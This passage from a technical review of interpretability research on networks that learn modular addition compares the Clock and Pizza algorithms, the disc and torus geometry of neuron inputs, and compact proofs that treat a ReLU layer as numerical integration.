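and u² contains 2 cos ωa cos ωb, the product that the Clock algorithm requires. The "=" could supply such an offset, because it adds the same numbers to the state whatever a and b are. Rangamani does not report whether the network works this way, or why W₂ needs 32 parts when the other matrices need 12.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in two-layer networks. Networks with tanh seemed to learn several frequencies at roughly the same time, whereas networks with a squaring function learned them one after another. They attribute the difference to tanh's lack of a squared term and leave the mechanism to future work. They also construct a recurrent network that squares instead of applying tanh, which makes the multiplication explicit. Its state-to-state matrix is made up of separate blocks, one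 per frequency. The recurrent networks they trained on a related task came close to this block structure, which they count as partial evidence that training can produce the construction.

Recurrent networks can also have multiplication built in. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) use each input number to select a matrix that multiplies the state, so the network can add b by rotating the state by an angle specific to b. They trained on sums of 2 to 10 numbers and tested on sums of 500. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a version that acts on pairs of state values scored 1.00 for every modulus up to 50. An ordinary recurrent network was perfect on short sums, but on the long ones it scored 0.37 for modulus 25 and 0.07 for modulus 50. These low scores are weak evidence against rotation in ordinary recurrent networks,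 because a version that could only rotate its state did no better at those two moduli. Small errors in the angles probably add up over 500 steps.

### Adding with pictures

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer diffusion transformer to add modulo 23, with handwritten letters from A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives pictures of the two operands and must draw the letter for their sum. They trained it on 90% of the pairs and put (a, b) and (b, a) in the same set, so that the model could not answer a test question by swapping the operands of a training example.

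With a single picture per letter, the network grokked and relied on four of the 11 frequencies (1, 3, 7 and 9). Its attention weights and the information they carry both contain waves in the individual operands, and the products of those waves dominate just before the MLP's nonlinear function. Attention therefore multiplies the waves in this network, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer it did so for only two of five frequencies. The formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum explain 87% to 96% of the variance at the four frequencies.

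With 256 different pictures per letter, the same layout failed to generalise, even when Kim and colleagues made it wider. It reached 94% to 95% accuracy once they added a feedforward layer before attention. This layer sorted the varied pictures into clusters by letter. The network now drew each picture in 50 steps. To find out when it does the arithmetic, they swapped the half-finished picture for a noisy picture of a wrong letter and let the process continue. The network corrected some of the swaps made early on, but none made from step 20 onwards. Around that point, the energy in the MLP spread from the few key frequencies to many. Across several moduli and a second data set of Japanese characters, the timing of this spread predicted the step at which correction failed (R² = 0.84).

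The swap tests only the picture, so its link to the frequencies remains a correlation. Kim and colleagues also tracked a measure of rank, which needs no Fourier transform, and it changed in much the same way. Such a measure could be useful for tasks where nobody knows which frequencies, if any, to look for.

### Other learning rules

All these networks learned by backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. *Grokking Can Be Steered* varies this learning rule in networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons that add modulo 31. With backpropagation and Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into weight updates, the first hidden layer had an effective size of about 154 neurons, the size it would have if 154 neurons had equally strong outgoing weights and the rest had none. Giving every neuron a learning signal of equal strength raised the effective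 size to 254 and lowered test accuracy by about two percentage points.

Deep feedback control also led to grokking, with about 235 effective neurons. In this method, a controller nudges the output towards the right answer, and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. But the signals still travel back through the network's own weights and carry a filtered version of the gradient. Networks trained with two rules that instead send errors back through fixed random matrices only memorised the training pairs, as did networks trained with a rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient value. The Fourier solution thus appears when the learning rule differs somewhat from backpropagation, but not when it abandons backpropagation completely.

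The paper reports the same algorithm under every learning rule that generalised, but the evidence is mixed. The Clock formula explains 90% of the variance in the logits under deep feedback control, but only 57% under ordinary backpropagation and 42% under backpropagation with equalised signals. The last two figures are far below those for most of the transformers of Nanda and colleagues. However, the fitted formula alone gets every unseen pair right for both versions of backpropagation, and distance irrelevance, a statistic designed to separate Clock from Pizza, favours Clock throughout. For backpropagation, the formula therefore captures what determines the answer but leaves about half of the variance in the logits unexplained.

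### Addition as a component

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) made addition one part of a larger task. Their two-layer transformer reads assignments such as c = 1 and b = 17, then a sum such as b + 19, and gives the result modulo 59. They held out about 30% of the number pairs in every form, so if 1 + 3 was held out, c + 3 was too whenever c stood for 1. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum. The network scored 99.4% on unseen pairs and 99.6% on unseen positions.

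The network learned to add plain numbers first and to look up variables later. In the trained network, the first attention layer attaches each variable's name to its number, the second uses the names to fetch the right numbers, and the MLP adds them. Exoo and colleagues tested this account by skipping the lookup and feeding the MLP what the second attention layer would have delivered for each pair of numbers. This isolated circuit got 99.94% of all pairs right, which is strong evidence that the same part of the network handles both numbers and variables.

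Their evidence for waves is weaker. They show one neuron, number 70, whose input closely matches a formula of Gromov's at frequency 11. The formula describes the neuron's input, not how the MLP multiplies. The analysis of the mechanism also rests on a single training run.

### What the recurrence supports

Fourier features evidently do not depend on attention, ReLU or one particular learning rule. This is evidence that the features are universal, but much weaker evidence that the circuits are, because the multiplication happens in different places in the transformer and the diffusion model, and nobody has located it in the recurrent network. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Kim and colleagues chose modular addition because its known solution gave them something to compare with, and a search for waves can miss whatever else a network does.

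All of these experiments used modular addition, which has circular symmetry, so testing more architectures on it cannot show whether the waves would appear without that symmetry. Rangamani points out that the trained recurrent network used six of 56 frequencies, while most theoretical constructions for the task use all of them. Since the task permits both solutions, its symmetry does not explain the small number, which must come from the training.

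## The Clock and Pizza dispute over which algorithm the networks use

Networks of quite different designs put the numbers on circles when they learn modular addition, but the circles do not determine how a network then adds. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued this from two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention, like the transformer that adds modulo 113. In Model A, they held the attention weights constant, so that attention always adds the embeddings of a and b in equal shares. Both models learned almost perfect circles and answer every pair correctly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model B runs the Clock algorithm and that Model A runs a new one, the Pizza algorithm. (One sentence in their paper swaps the two labels, but everywhere else Model A is the Pizza.)

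If such a small change in architecture changes the algorithm, universality fails even on a very simple task, and an explanation of one network is a poor guide to the next. In 2025 a group based mainly at McGill University argued instead that all these networks share one algorithm.

### Adding by averaging

The Clock algorithm multiplies waves in a by waves in b. Model A's attention cannot do this multiplication because it gives a and b the same weight regardless of their values. So the MLP receives only the sum of the two embeddings, up to a constant factor.

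The average of two numbers' positions on a circle can be used to find their sum. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 modulo 12, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and each sum has its own line. These lines divide the disc into slices, which give the Pizza algorithm its name.

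For one frequency k, with ω = 2πk/59, the algorithm has four steps.

1. The embedding places a and b on a circle at the angles ωa and ωb.
2. Attention averages the two points, which gives the coordinates
 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2) and cos(ω(a − b)/2) · sin(ω(a + b)/2)
3. The MLP doubles the angle and makes the first factor positive:
 |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b)) and |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · sin(ω(a + b))
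4. The output weights score every candidate answer c:
 |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The final score is the Clock's score times an extra factor, which depends on how far apart a and b are.

Step 3 can avoid multiplying one input by the other by using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than 0.17. A ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained networks use more neurons than this requires and get closer to a pure wave. Zhong and colleagues analyzed an MLP with two hidden layers that starts by adding the two embeddings. For one of its circles, they found 44 neurons in the first hidden layer whose combined output closely follows a single wave at twice the angle. The second layer's ReLU was unnecessary, since accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly when they removed it.

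### Nearly opposite numbers

If two numbers are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. On a clock face, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, although the two pairs have different sums. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite.

One of Model A's three main circles has frequency 17. On it, the number 30 is at 38/59 of a turn and 4 is at 9/59, so they are 29/59 of a turn apart, just short of half. Their midpoint is |cos(π · 29/59)| = 0.027 from the centre. The right answer, 34, therefore scores 0.027, compared with 1 for the right answer when the two inputs are equal. It leads the next-best answer by less than 0.0002, so a slight flaw in the weights could make a wrong answer score higher.

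Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. Model A's other main circles have frequencies 3 and 15 (the paper lists 15 as 44, which is the same wave run backwards). On these circles, the midpoint of 30 and 4 is 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre, respectively. If the three circles count equally, the right answer scores 0.90 in total and leads the best wrong one by 0.07, which is still small compared with the lead of 1.06 for two equal inputs.

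Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness when they removed circles from the embedding. With only its strongest circle, Model A got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely for certain differences between a and b. With its three strongest circles, it got 91.4% right. Model B kept 100% accuracy with its three strongest circles, and with only one, its accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Model A's embedding also contains fainter circles at twice the main frequencies, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between two numbers, so nearly opposite numbers become neighbours. At frequency 34, the numbers 30 and 4 are 58/59 of a turn apart, which puts them right next to each other. Their midpoint is close to the edge of the circle, and its angle already corresponds to the full sum, so the network does not have to double it. The score from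 an accompanying circle is

−cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

where ω still belongs to the main circle. For 30 and 4, this gives the right answer 0.999. For two equal inputs, it gives the right answer −1, so the accompanying circle does harm exactly where the main circle is most reliable. The formula explains 97% to 98% of the variance in the logits when only an accompanying circle remains.

These circles matter little in the finished model, which still reaches 99.7% accuracy without them. (That figure is hard to reconcile with the 91.4% above, since both seem to describe the three main circles.) After 600 epochs of a similar training run, removing an accompanying circle had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form early to compensate for the main circles' weak spots, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

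### Measuring the difference

To classify large numbers of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The responses to changes in each embedding form a gradient, and the measure is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The gradients are identical in the Pizza algorithm, because the network adds the embeddings before doing anything else. They generally differ in the Clock algorithm, which multiplies values computed from the two embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

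Distance irrelevance looks at the logit of the right answer:

distance irrelevance = (standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the difference between the inputs almost entirely determines the correct logit, as the Pizza's extra factor would cause, and near 1 if the difference hardly affects it.

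| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | ordinary |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the three strongest circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Classification by Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

The researchers treat a distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and one above 0.4 as typical of the Clock. High values are harder to interpret, because an exact Clock would give the right answer the same logit for every input pair, making the measure zero divided by zero. A high value therefore reflects the pattern of a network's imperfections. In Model B, these depended on the sum a + b, which surprised the researchers.

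The most direct evidence for the Pizza is how well its formula fits. After isolating each of Model A's main circles, Zhong and colleagues compared all 59 × 59 × 59 logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance and the Clock formula 75.4% to 75.6%. Because the formulas differ only in the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance by the same measure even in a perfect Pizza, so its score doesn't mean that the model is three-quarters Clock.

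By this standard, the transformer that adds modulo 113 is not a pure Pizza, since the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in its logits. It could still be a Pizza with corrections, because Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that waves at twice the key frequencies can make a Pizza network's logits look like a Clock's.

### The effect of attention and width

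Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions to see when each algorithm appears. An attention rate of 0 gives Model A's architecture and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. Yip and colleagues describe the scale in reverse. In one-layer transformers with a residual stream 128 numbers wide, the measures changed sharply from Pizza values to Clock values as the rate rose. When Zhong and colleagues also varied the width from 32 to 512, the change occurred at higher attention rates in wider networks.

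"The Clock and the Pizza" proposes that attention and the MLP compete to do the nonlinear part of the work. A wider network has a more capable MLP, while each attention weight remains a single number. Several attempts to train networks of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention produced one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. It is a Pizza by the paper's own definition, so ordinary attention does not always lead to a Clock. A Pizza-like pattern also appeared early in the training of a network with ordinary attention but later disappeared.

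These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In the rest, plots of the embedding showed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues called these networks non-circular and left them for future study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for the odd shapes in plots of the embeddings. These plots use the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which can have different frequencies. In an MLP that adds modulo 91, plotting two directions of the same frequency gave a circle, while plotting a direction of frequency 35 against one of frequency 8 gave a looping curve. The supposedly non-circular networks may therefore contain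 ordinary circles that are hidden when directions from different circles are plotted together.

### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues built their case on what they call simple neurons. The input to a simple neuron, before the ReLU, is one wave in a plus one wave in b, both of the same frequency:

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + φ′)

Here n is the modulus, f is the frequency, and φ and φ′ are the phases. Nanda and colleagues had described their transformer's neurons with products of waves as well. The difference arises partly because they fitted the neurons' activations after the ReLU, which turns a sum of two waves into something that contains products. He and colleagues prove that enough single-frequency neurons, with suitably varied phases and frequencies, together approximately pick out the right answer.

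McCracken and colleagues use the Chinese Remainder Theorem to explain how the frequencies work together. By this theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its value modulo 91, because 91 = 7 × 13 and the factors have no common divisor greater than 1. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 has remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists.

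A wave can pick out such a set. Modulo 91, a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers, so it peaks at every number with a given remainder modulo 13. A prime modulus has no factors besides 1 and itself, but something similar happens. Modulo 59, adding 7 to a number moves it by only 1/59 of a turn at frequency 17, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. So if the wave peaks at 0, it is also high at 7, 14, 45 and 52. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and the output weights select the number that is in all of them.

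They also estimate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies of equal strength. With a probability of at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. Since ln n is 4.1 for a modulus of 59 and 4.7 for 113, five frequencies would be enough for both. This is an estimate, not a strict bound, because the derivation approximates the waves near their peaks. It predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks trained on moduli up to several thousand followed such a curve closely.

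The causal evidence comes from McCracken and colleagues, who replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks trained with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, using ten random seeds for each. In every layer of the MLPs, sums of simple waves preserved 100% accuracy across a large part of this range. In transformers, simple waves fitted the first MLP layer well, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

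The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is looser than the name suggests. Networks of every type trained modulo 66 (2 × 3 × 11) used frequencies that give exact sets more often than other frequencies. In 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91, all frequencies were about equally common, whether or not they gave exact sets. Most of the networks make no use of the modulus's factors, so the factors can hardly be essential to how the networks work.

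The Clock and the Pizza both rely on agreement between frequencies. In each, the scores from several frequencies add up, and the right answer is where they all peak. The dispute was about how a network gets from two embeddings to a wave in a + b at a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues deliberately leave that step open. They define an algorithm as the strategy of the whole network and accept that its features can be "computed by very different pizza or clock circuits". Their claim of a single algorithm is plausible at that level, but it does not contradict Zhong and colleagues, who used "algorithm" to mean the circuits.

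### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the circuits are the same too. They take all the neurons of one frequency together and ask what shape their inputs form as a and b run through all pairs. Write θ for the angle of a number on the circle at that frequency. If every neuron has the same phase φ for both numbers, its input is

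cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The phase differs from neuron to neuron, but the expressions in brackets are the same for all of them. The inputs to all the neurons together therefore contain only two independent numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Over all pairs, these sums fill a flat disc twice the size of the Pizza's disc. If the phases for a and b are instead independent of each other, the four numbers cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b remain separate. They trace out a torus, the surface of a ring, with one direction around it for a and another for b.

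Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' theorem assumes that all the neurons are simple, that the phases for a and b follow the same distribution, and that the phases spread over a continuous range. Under these assumptions, the first layer must contain a disc or a torus and cannot contain the Clock's circle, on which a pair's position depends only on its sum. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

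The theorem contributes less to that conclusion than it may seem. A wave in a plus a wave in b never contains a wave in a + b, so assuming simple neurons already excludes the Clock from the first layer. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the neurons of trained networks are simple, which has to be measured.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' measurements are good. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B and analysed the neurons of one frequency in each. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the same disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four types: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that add the embeddings, and MLPs that receive them side by side. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activates it most. This pair should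 have a = b when the two phases are equal. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distributions for the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 between either transformer and the side-by-side MLP, which usually had a torus.

The torus avoids the Pizza's weakness. The input to a neuron with phases φ and φ′ can be rewritten as

2 cos((θₐ − θ_b + φ − φ′)/2) · cos((θₐ + θ_b + φ + φ′)/2)

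If the phases are equal in every neuron, the first factor vanishes for the same nearly opposite pairs in all of them. If the phases differ, each neuron is weak at a different distance between a and b, so the others can compensate.

The side-by-side MLP casts doubt on the measures that Zhong and colleagues used. It has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, both typical of a Clock, although it has no attention and cannot multiply before the ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the measures instead detect whether neurons have different phases for a and b. Model B's scores are therefore weak evidence that its attention multiplies.

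### How much the geometry settles

Together with the replacement experiments, these results are strong evidence that most of these transformers begin much like the Pizza, with an MLP that receives mainly a sum of waves in a and waves in b. They do not show that the rest of the computation is the same. A term that adds little to the variance of the neurons' inputs can still affect how the logits respond to a and b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b, and they describe attention there as a weak source of nonlinearity.

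Their own figures also show a difference between the two kinds of transformer, which are 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance and 0.775 apart on gradient symmetricity. The table labels the second gap a "very strong difference", yet the text calls the two kinds "very close to each other under all metrics". The distributions overlap, so neither measure identifies every network, but gradient symmetricity still separates the two groups considerably.

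The transformer that adds modulo 113 combines features of both algorithms. Its attention multiplies waves at two of the five key frequencies, as the Clock requires, while its ReLU handles the other three, much as in the Pizza. The diffusion model of Kim and colleagues is closer to a pure Clock, because its attention does the multiplying. The claim that the Clock does not occur in practice is therefore too broad, even if it holds for most transformers of the kind Zhong and colleagues trained.

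Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also give a more cautious summary of their findings in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They write that both architectures contain both motifs, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in a + b in later layers and in the logits. This describes the evidence better than the claim that one of the algorithms does not exist. Other researchers have not settled on one account either. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, from June 2026, still presents the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms, but also cites the claim that a single scheme covers both.

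Results on another arithmetic task give a reason not to infer a network's computation from the geometry of its activations. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) trained a transformer to pick out one digit of a number written in a given base. The activations contained the intermediate quantities of the textbook formula, but interventions showed that the answer depended on other information from earlier in the network. For modular addition, a decisive experiment would remove everything except the disc from the inputs to Model B's neurons, then check whether the logits keep their shape as well as their accuracy. McCracken and colleagues came close to this when they replaced neurons with simple waves, but they tested networks they had trained themselves and judged the result by accuracy, which can reach 100% with either a Clock or a Pizza.

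## The ReLU layer explained as numerical integration and checked by proof

Descriptions of the Clock and the Pizza specify which waves enter and leave the MLP. To confirm that the ReLU layer turns one set into the other, Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. ran their networks on every pair of numbers. Gromov gave a formula for the whole computation, but for networks whose activation function is squaring instead of ReLU. Yip et al. object that Gromov mainly showed that each trained neuron has one dominant frequency, which does not establish that the network follows the formula.

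Running the network on every input pair shows that the layer works, but doing so requires no understanding of how. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how much work it saves in proving that a network is accurate.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues' test case is a transformer that takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so most of its attention goes to the largest, and it copies whatever it attends to. They trained 151 of these networks from different random weights, and on average the networks get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

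A proof of accuracy consists of a verifier, which is a program that reads the weights and computes a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A verifier with this property is called sound. A sound verifier built on a wrong explanation produces a low number, not a false guarantee. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the verifier needs, and its tightness is how close the number comes to the true accuracy.

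Brute force, which runs the model on every input, is the baseline for having no understanding of it. It gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Running half the inputs and counting the rest as wrong halves both the computation and the accuracy that can be guaranteed. An explanation has to offer a better trade-off between the two. Gross told Filan (2025), in the interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that brute force takes a minute or so for four numbers. Each additional number multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so the same computer would need more than 100,000 years for ten numbers.

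Gross and colleagues wrote 102 different proofs. These are some of their results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Three different numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The verifier only has to consider three numbers at a time because attention computes a weighted average. Besides the largest number and the last one, where the network gives its answer, an input may contain several others that push the answer towards a wrong value. A mixture of them can't cause a larger error than the worst of them alone, so the verifier can test them one by one. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points.

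Considering only two numbers at a time means bounding parts of the network separately, and the worst cases of those parts can contradict each other. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is an input between 0 and 63. The total is always 0. But the first part is lowest at 0, when y is 0, and the second is lowest at −63, when y is 63, so separate bounds guarantee only that the total is at least −63. The averaging trick moves the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which doubles the guarantee for the network.

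Ordinary ablations replace the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or typical values. These proofs in effect replace them with the most damaging values possible, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. This is a much harsher test, and explanations that fit the network better give better guarantees. For example, several of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Networks closer to this pattern got better guarantees from proofs of the same kind, although in the clearest case this explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

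The harshness also causes the main problem, which is that a proof can end up guaranteeing practically nothing. The attention scores come from a product of several weight matrices. Keeping only the strongest pattern of the finished product introduces little error. But if one simplifies each matrix before multiplying and assumes that the leftovers combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless noise. In a real network they mostly cancel, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross gave Filan the example of random directions in a high-dimensional space, which are almost always nearly perpendicular, though one has to compare every pair to be certain.

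### One rectangle per neuron

Gross also told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. The networks that find the largest number have no MLP, so Yip and colleagues, including Gross and Agrawal, studied the ReLU layer in modular addition. Their main network has the same design as Zhong and colleagues' Model A, with constant attention and modulus 59. It has 512 neurons and the key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

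For most neurons, a single frequency k explains more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. Write ω = 2πk/59 and s = ω(a + b)/2, which is half the angle of the sum. Up to a constant factor, a neuron with phase φ then has

input: cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(s + φ)

weight to candidate answer c: cos(ωc + 2φ)

The input matches what the Pizza algorithm predicts. The weights are surprising because each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. For the neurons of frequency 12, a line of slope 2 fits the phases with an R² above 0.99.

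If we ignore the factor with a − b for now, the neuron adds ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) to the logit for c, times a constant that reflects the neuron's strength. If we plot this expression as a curve for φ from −π to π, each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase and whose width is the neuron's strength. The sum of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve, as in numerical integration.

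The exact area takes four steps.

1. Substitute θ = s + φ. The curve repeats every 2π, so the limits can stay the same. The weight becomes cos(2θ − δ), where δ = 2s − ωc = ω(a + b − c).
2. ReLU(cos θ) is zero except between −π/2 and π/2, where it equals cos θ. So the area is the integral of cos θ · cos(2θ − δ) over that range.
3. Expand cos(2θ − δ) into cos 2θ cos δ + sin 2θ sin δ. The sine part drops out because its contributions at θ and −θ cancel.
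4. This leaves cos δ times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ, which is the integral of ½(cos θ + cos 3θ). Between −π/2 and π/2 it equals ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

The result is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − ωc) = (2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c))

and this wave peaks at the right answer. Putting the factor with a − b back gives the Pizza formula. Its size just scales the result. When it is negative, it turns the input wave upside down, which is the same as shifting φ by π. That shift moves 2φ by a full circle, so the weights do not change and neither does the area.

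The weights therefore need the doubled phase. If they were cos(ωc + φ), the area would be a multiple of cos(s − ωc), which peaks at half the sum, and the area would change sign whenever the factor containing a − b changed sign.

A handful of neurons is already enough for a decent approximation. Take five with evenly spaced phases, and let a + b and c both be 0, so that c is the right answer:

| Phase | Activation | Weight to c | Height of rectangle |
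|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72° and −72° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 each |
| 144° and −144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |

The heights add up to 0.5. Each rectangle is 2π/5 wide, so the total area is 0.628, against an exact value of 0.667.

The trained network uses more than a hundred neurons for frequency 12, but their phases are less evenly spaced. The gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The gaps between randomly scattered points vary about as much, although Yip and colleagues call the phases roughly uniform. The uneven spacing makes the rectangles overlap in some places and leave holes in others.

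### What the proof covers

Treating the layer as an integral lets us bound its error without running any inputs. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the proof deals with |x|/2. The curve for this part never has a slope steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, it differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these possible errors and the small deviations from exact phase doubling takes one pass over the neurons, and the total bounds the error for all 3,481 pairs.

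Yip and colleagues compared these guarantees with the actual errors, which they computed by brute force. They divided both by the average size of the integral, so a guarantee of 1 or more would be useless.

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The guaranteed error bounds are 10 to 16 times as large as the actual errors because the proof adds up every possible error, while in the network an overlap largely offsets the gap next to it. Yip and colleagues do not know how to account for this with little computation.

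Splitting the ReLU also matters for the proof. When Yip and colleagues bounded the ReLU as a whole, the guaranteed errors were between 0.8 and 1.3 times the average integral, so the proof guaranteed nothing at frequency 12. With the split, they proved that numerical integration accounts for much of what the layer does at its main frequencies. This doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy, because the proof leaves out the x/2 part, the connection that bypasses the MLP, and several smaller terms. They list a bound that includes every term as future work.

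Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Of these 100, 78 followed the doubling rule closely at all their key frequencies. The 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the actual integration errors were small at 295 of them. At those 295, the median guaranteed bound on the error was about half the average size of the integral. Yip and colleagues conclude that most trained networks integrate in this way. However, 78 is barely half of 151, though some of the 51 networks they set aside may follow the rule too.

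### Repairing nearly opposite inputs

The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. This at first seemed to contradict the whole account, because a network with constant attention cannot run the Clock algorithm. But when Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of |x|/2, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%, so something in the x/2 part had made the Clock formula fit better.

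The main wave cannot be responsible, because in this part its contributions cancel over a full circle of phases. But most neurons also receive a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12 have one at 24, and neurons of frequency 22 have one at 15, because a wave of frequency 44 is one of frequency 15 run backwards (44 = 59 − 15). The phase of this second wave is twice the main phase plus half a turn. It therefore lines up with the doubled phase in the output weights, and adds a multiple of

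−cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

to the logit. This is the score of Zhong and colleagues' accompanying circles, which favours the right answer just where the Pizza's own score vanishes.

Suppose the correction is 0.3 times as strong as the main term. The Pizza algorithm alone gives the right answer a score of 1 when the inputs are equal, 0.71 when they are a quarter turn apart and 0 when they are opposite. With the correction, these scores become 0.7, 0.71 and 0.3. They depend much less on a − b, so a formula that ignores a − b fits them better. In the other networks, too, the second-strongest frequency was double the main one for about 84% of the neurons.

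### Is compression the right test of completeness?

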